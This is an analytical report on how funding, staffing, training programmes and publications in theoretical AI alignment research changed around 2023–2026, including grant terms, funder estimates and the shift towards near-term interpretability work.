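A theorist can fail by proving that an approach cannot work, for example that no fast algorithm can find the estimator a debate protocol needs. That result is publishable, and other researchers can check it. A theorist can also fail by spending a year on an idea and getting nowhere. This too can save other people time, but to outsiders it may look the same as a year of doing very little.

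The Austrian programme is the most explicit about accepting failure, and tells applicants so in advance. About a quarter of its grantees reported that they had not achieved their original aims. Vingre found that some failed projects still led to new methods or collaborations, and that most grantees had no trouble publishing. These findings are encouraging, but they rely on the grantees' own accounts.

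Manifund's first grant to Timaeus also allowed for failure. According to Richardson, the aim was to find out whether the research agenda was viable, so a clear negative answer would have counted as success. It might even have been good value if it had kept larger funders from spending millions on the same idea.

The Alignment Project's rules are stricter. If a team can't complete its project, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back unless the team has valid reasons. At the end, AISI checks whether the project achieved its agreed outcomes. A theorist can reduce the risk by choosing milestones carefully. For example, "find a fast algorithm or a counterexample, and publish the attempts that failed" is safer than "prove that a fast algorithm exists" because several different results would honestly meet it. AISI could suggest such milestones in its guidance.

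Whether a grant suits speculative theory depends largely on what researchers may do after they give up on an idea. If an approach fails in the eighth month of a two-year project grant, the team has to renegotiate or spend the remaining 16 months on something it no longer believes in. HHMI's researchers can simply change direction, and so can an organisation with a general support grant. Even Resolution's conditional funding depends on hiring and computing needs rather than on proving any particular theorem.

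For speculative theory, the prospect of another grant matters as much as the current one. A theorist who expects to lose all funding after a failure has a strong reason to present a dead end as slow progress, even if the funder says it tolerates risk. Regrantors can handle this better than most panels, because someone who has followed the work closely can tell whether it failed despite careful effort and fund the same person to try something else.

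## Has the mix of alignment research changed?

Theoretical alignment has far more money than it had in 2023, and its share of charitable funding probably rose in 2026, mainly because of one grant. There is less evidence of change in who does the research and what they publish, partly because the latest full counts stop in late 2025, before most of the new money arrived. Most of the growth has been in theory about neural networks, while agent foundations had fewer people in organised groups in 2025 than in 2023.

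### A much larger total

AI safety funding has grown so fast that theory could gain a lot of money and still receive a smaller share of the total. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In March 2026 it warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but it committed $352 million in August and in September expected to pass $1 billion for the year. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017. Resolution's $160 million is about 18 times that amount.

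The table adds up public estimates for nine funders.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Growth from January to June, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | A guess at AI safety's part of $1bn in planned giving |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | A job advertisement |
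| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Middle of an announced range |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20m | Not stated |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | A guess |
| Manifund | $6m | $6m | First six months, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4m | A plan to expand tenfold |
| Total | $541m | $1,780m | |

If all of Resolution's grant counts towards 2026, its share of the total is

160 / 1,780 ≈ 9%.

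If the grant counts as three equal yearly payments, the share is

(160 / 3) / 1,780 ≈ 3%.

The 3% is probably too low because it divides Resolution's grant by three but counts other multi-year grants in full. Funders promise much of the $1.78 billion in 2026 but will pay it over several years. Redwood Research's grant covers two years, for example, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. The 9% counts every grant in full, but it treats a grant that may never recur as a normal year's funding for theory. Resolution can also count on only $108 million of its grant, or 6% of the $1.78 billion, and will spend some of that on experiments.

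### What the total leaves out

About a third of the $1.78 billion comes from the estimates for Longview, which advises large donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. Both estimates are weak. If neither organisation gave anything, Resolution's one-year share would be 14%.

Some of the total also has little to do with alignment. The OpenAI Foundation's AI programme includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Jaan Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include liability laws and speed limits on AI development. If half of the $1.78 billion went to governance and other non-technical work, Resolution's share of the rest would be 18% or 6%, depending on how one counts the grant.

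Double counting is probably a smaller problem. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, a training organisation that now makes small grants, and Lightcone Commons gets money from Tallinn and from Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main donors. But BlueDot, Lightcone Commons and Manifund together make up less than 2% of the total. Longview could cause a larger overlap if some of the donations it recommends also appear under another funder's name.

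The list leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, nearly all of which is experimental. Nobody has published a good figure for that spending in 2026. If it were $500 million, including it would reduce Resolution's one-year share from 9% to 7%. The list also leaves out governments, which have backed some of the field's least conventional work, including ARIA's theory projects and LawZero, to which Canada and Germany have promised C$300 million.

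### Did theory's share of the money rise?

The *Overview* gives a total of $111.2 million for 2024, but this is too low for a fair comparison. It includes only $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, which later said it had committed $168 million that year. Using the larger figure raises the total to about $216 million. Theory would have needed about $19 million in 2024 on the one-year count, or $6.5 million on the three-year count, to have the same share then as Resolution alone has now.

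The known grants fall well short of both. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round gave about $0.7 million to Timaeus, Simplex, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Sam Eisenstat. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists the funding that research groups had publicly announced for 2023 and 2024, including $123,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, $60,000 for Dovetail and $55,000 for Tamsin Leake's work on QACI. Nobody has worked out how much of Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending went to theory, but the amount would have had to be several million dollars to change the result.

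Theory's share of charitable money therefore seems likely to have risen, although public money makes this less certain. ARIA's theory call alone was worth £3.5 million, which would have taken theory most of the way to the $6.5 million if all of it counted towards 2024. The rise also depends almost entirely on Resolution. The only other large theory grant in Coefficient Giving's September update is the initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute. Without Resolution, theory's share could easily have fallen even as its funding grew several times over.

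### Who works on what?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025), the latest count of the whole field's staff, gives 620 people in technical AI safety. Eight worked on agent foundations: 5 at Dovetail, 2 at CORAL and 1 at Orthogonal. Another 14 worked at groups that develop theory about neural networks, if one counts Timaeus and Simplex with ARC instead of under interpretability. Together these 22 people made up 3.5% of the 620. The other interpretability groups had 112 people, and organisations that mainly run evaluations had 100.

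That is a drop for agent foundations. The same list shows ten people on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) agent foundations team before it closed in 2024, more than the three remaining groups had combined.

The count is rough. Apart Research, for example, appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. One commenter objected that the method counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses many academics who do similar work. This is a serious gap when measuring diversification, because the count would leave out an economist at Yale or a statistician in Alberta who wins an Alignment Project grant.

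Estimates for single groups also vary too much to show a trend. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* put Timaeus at ten people in 2023, when its core team was four, and the 2025 edition put it at eight. The 2023 edition's guess was that about 1,000 people were training models to give better outputs, while the 2025 edition's estimate was more than 500 "in some sense". The reviewers probably changed whom they included, since AI companies are unlikely to have halved those teams during a boom.

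Hiring since then should have raised theory's share. According to the 2025 count, the field's staff had been growing by 21% a year. At that rate, the field would have about 1,050 people by mid-2028, when Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80, or 4–8% of the total. But some of Resolution's staff will be engineers or support staff, and others were already in the field at Timaeus or the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving's commitments have also risen sixfold in two years, so experimental groups may grow much faster than 21% a year.

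### What new researchers are learning

Large training programmes give a more recent view, because their mentors' subjects influence what new researchers work on. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that summer's cohort was the programme's largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The streams it profiles, each a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda, include one on agent foundations and one at ARC, which wanted fellows with a strong mathematical background. Most of the others are experimental.

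MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an analysis of how the programme selected that cohort, sorts 34 experimental streams by subject. Thirteen were on AI control and oversight, 11 on dangerous capabilities, 8 on interpretability, 2 on security and 1 on something else. One stream is counted in two groups. The analysis leaves out Neel Nanda's interpretability stream, which had a separate selection process, and three mentors who had dropped out.

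After the winter of 2023–24, MATS planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance", and it now has more streams on control and on dangerous capabilities than on interpretability. It did diversify, but largely from one kind of experiment to others. The programme still has a theory track, but it is small.

The selection analysis also suggests that mathematicians tend to go into interpretability. Of the qualities MATS scored, mathematical skill mattered most for interpretability streams. With the other scores held equal, a mathematics score one standard deviation higher roughly tripled the odds that at least one interpretability stream would rank an applicant. This estimate is imprecise, because the interpretability streams ranked only 41 of their 604 applicants, but it fits the drift seen among PIBBSS fellows. Mathematical skill made little difference for the streams on dangerous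 capabilities. Someone with the mathematical ability for theory is also a strong candidate for experimental interpretability, which has many more jobs.

The mix of research also depends on who chooses the mentors. *MATS mentor selection* describes a group of advisers, most of whom worked in several fields. Six had worked on control or attacking models and six on interpretability, but only three on cooperative AI, agent foundations or value alignment. A panel like that can still choose theorists, but few of its members could judge whether an unfamiliar theory is promising.

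### Counting papers and posts

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers work from the end of November 2024 to the end of November 2025. The outputs listed under each research area add up to about 772, excluding separate lists for the AI companies. Theory accounts for 65 of these (8.4%), evaluations and attacks on models for 183, and various kinds of interpretability for roughly 200.

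The review's theory share is higher than in other counts. Silva and Oduro classified conference papers and put agent foundations at 0.6% of AI safety papers in 2025. The review's agent foundations category has 10 outputs, or 1.3%. The review also includes blog posts, and its theory heading covers more than agent foundations.

*Theory*, the review's summary of that heading, divides the 65 outputs into nine areas. Two mainly concern trained networks and the training process: heuristic explanations, with 5 outputs, and asymptotic guarantees, with 4. The other seven, with 56 outputs in total, concern agents, goals or concepts more generally. For example, four outputs on "tiling agents" are about how an aligned system could modify itself without becoming unaligned. Another nine are on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

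Some theory appears elsewhere in the review. Interpretability includes 14 outputs on how networks change during training and 13 on the geometry of their internal activity, subjects close to the work of Timaeus and Simplex. Much of this work is experimental, so counting all 27 outputs as theory would overstate the amount of theory. Conversely, *Theory for aligning multiple AIs*, an area of game theory with an estimated ten full-time researchers, includes some work that is not theory. Judging by their titles, at least four of its outputs are studies of how language models compete or cooperate. Others are clearly theoretical, such as a paper on equilibria between programs that can simulate each other.

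The review can't show whether theory grew. It has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. But in *Methodology*, their account of how they made it, the reviewers write, "We looked harder and the field has grown." They estimate that the field grew by around 20% a year, which would have turned 200 links into about 290 by 2025. Most of the other 510 would then come from a more thorough search. The reviewers also reorganised their categories and added new ones, so an area can grow or shrink between editions without any researcher changing subject.

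The review's search probably missed theory from outside the field. It covered papers that mentioned AI alignment, AI safety or steerability in the title or abstract, papers by about 120 AI safety researchers, and forum posts. It would have missed a relevant theorem by an economist who used none of those terms, unless somebody had linked to it. The review also had errors in what it included. A reader from AE Studio, whose work the review covers, reported that three outputs listed under the studio's name had invented titles but correct links.

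Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers from AI companies, two of which were about safety by design. No newer breakdown by topic exists for comparison. The 2025 review lists 54 outputs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, but groups them by company.

Paper counts also lag behind funding. The review's period ended more than two months before the Alignment Project announced its awards and seven months before Resolution launched. The next edition should show more theory papers, but their number may be harder to interpret. If an AI can prove a well-posed theorem for a few thousand dollars, a small group could publish dozens of results a year without settling any of the questions that make alignment difficult.

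### Two kinds of theory

The figures for money, people and papers look different once agent foundations is separated from theory about neural networks:

| | Theory about neural networks | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Timaeus raised about $0.6m in 2023; Resolution has up to $160m, for experiments as well as theory | CORAL spent about $0.4m in a year; no known grant since 2023 comes close to Resolution's |
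| People in 2025 | 14 | 8, after MIRI's team of ten closed |
| Outputs in the 2025 review | 9, plus some of 27 under interpretability | 10 on a narrow definition, 56 on a broad one |

Agent foundations does best on outputs and has the least money per output. It could be cheap and productive, but this could also reflect how the review counts outputs, since a short forum post and a paper from a year-long experiment each count as one. Many of the 56 outputs probably came from people outside the three small groups, including academics and independent researchers who are not in the headcount.

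Funding for agent foundations may have fallen since 2023, because MIRI no longer pays for a team. Newer groups have received ARIA grants and a few small private ones, but not enough to support a team of MIRI's former size. Resolution lists agent foundations among its interests, but when it launched it had not committed to hiring a research director for it. Hiring one would hardly change the combined total for theory, but could double the size of agent foundations.

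### The turn towards near-term work

As funding for theory grew, some of the more exploratory experimental work became more practical. Interpretability had been the closest thing to basic science in mainstream alignment research, because many researchers wanted to explain completely how a network computes its answers. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, on FAR.AI's website, describes how his team prioritised problems it could test on today's models. He advises researchers to identify the obstacles to safe artificial general intelligence, then use whatever method helps, even one as simple as reading a model's written reasoning.

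Anthropic's interpretability team has similarly shifted from trying to explain networks fully to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). A complete explanation had proved difficult, while tools that translate a network's internal activity into text were improving, and Anthropic already used them in monitoring.

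Both teams had good reasons, having spent years on the ambitious version and found it harder than they hoped. But an 18-month limit would rule out most of the theory in the UK and American programmes, some of which give researchers three years or more. If other teams adopt similar limits, longer-term research will depend even more on outside funders. The 2025 review shows that the teams' change of direction had barely started to affect publications, with 3 outputs on pragmatic interpretability, 33 on reverse-engineering networks and 44 on splitting their activity into features.

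Some of the programmes meant to diversify the field have moved the same way. ARIA shifted its focus from gatekeepers for advanced AI to cybersecurity, and PIBBSS reported more work on current machine-learning systems. Resolution's subject matter goes against this trend, but its work is driven by the same urgency. Even the funders putting new money into theory favour work that could be useful soon.

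### Does the share matter?

Efforts to diversify alignment research can increase an area's funding even as its share of the field's total shrinks. For example, if theory's budget grew from $5 million to $50 million while the whole field's grew from $100 million to $1.5 billion, theory's share would fall from 5% to 3.3% despite the tenfold increase.

For someone who wants insurance against the failure of mainstream methods, the absolute figure matters more than the share. Whether a team of 40 theorists can find a workable guarantee does not depend much on whether the field has 600 experimenters or 6,000. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which explains the company's contribution to the Alignment Project, makes a version of this argument, saying that if the leading methods don't scale as expected, the world will need outside groups doing "foundational, conceptual, and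 uncorrelated work". On that view, theory should be judged mainly by whether it would still hold if the mainstream approach failed. A theorem that assumes developers will keep training models as they do now counts towards the theory budget but provides less insurance than its cost suggests.

For careers and decisions, the share of researchers who do theory matters more than the number of theorists. When only a few per cent do theory, few mentors can train newcomers in it and few reviewers can judge it. These problems can persist even as the number rises, because hiring committees, conferences and grant panels tend to reflect the field's overall make-up.

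Resolution's founders make a third comparison, between safety research and AI development. Their *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that careful research is already under way at universities and small non-profits but is too slow, because AI developers have more resources and get feedback faster. By that standard, a tenfold increase in theory could still be inadequate if AI's capabilities advance faster than the theory does. The comparison is also a poor reason to worry about theory's share of safety funding, since experimental safety researchers are trying to catch up with the same developers.

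For now, the absolute increase seems more important than the relative one. Theory started with so few researchers that even a few dozen more could make new kinds of project possible, such as joint work between learning theorists and specialists in debate. The relative increase will matter more if those people later struggle to find successors.

### What would have happened anyway?

Some of the work would have existed without the new programmes. Economists such as Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris already studied incentives and hidden information, and might have applied their methods to AI anyway. If a grant only persuades a professor to describe an existing project as alignment research, the field's records will look more diverse while the research stays the same. A grant can also change the research by leading the professor to work on a new question, but the abstracts can be very similar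 in both cases.

It is also unclear what else the money would have funded. ARIA's budget would probably have gone to other scientific programmes, so its theory grants were largely extra money for alignment. Coefficient Giving could have spent the $160 million on experiments, but it says staff time is the main limit on its work, and a grant that large takes much less staff time per dollar than hundreds of small ones. Resolution may therefore have displaced few other projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post about Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes the same shortage across the field, where dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years but very few people can find and check projects for them. Some of the money that went to theory might otherwise not have been spent yet.

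Progress in AI is another possible cause. Once AI systems could do useful mathematics, some mathematicians and donors would probably have turned to alignment theory even if nobody had tried to diversify the field. But Resolution's founders came from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute, which earlier funding had supported. The earlier efforts may have mattered most because they ensured that an experienced group existed when a large funder was ready to pay for one.

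The data can't separate these explanations, because there is no similar field without such programmes to compare with alignment research. The *Shallow review* also stopped collecting funding data in 2025, after listing funding for many research areas in 2023 and 2024.

The Alignment Project offers the best chance of a partial answer. The UK AI Security Institute could follow the 60 teams it funded and the 41 it shortlisted but turned down, and compare those whose review scores were close to the cut-off. If most of the rejected teams went ahead with their projects using other money, the fund made little difference. If most returned to their old subjects, its effect was probably large, at least on researchers interested enough to write a full proposal.
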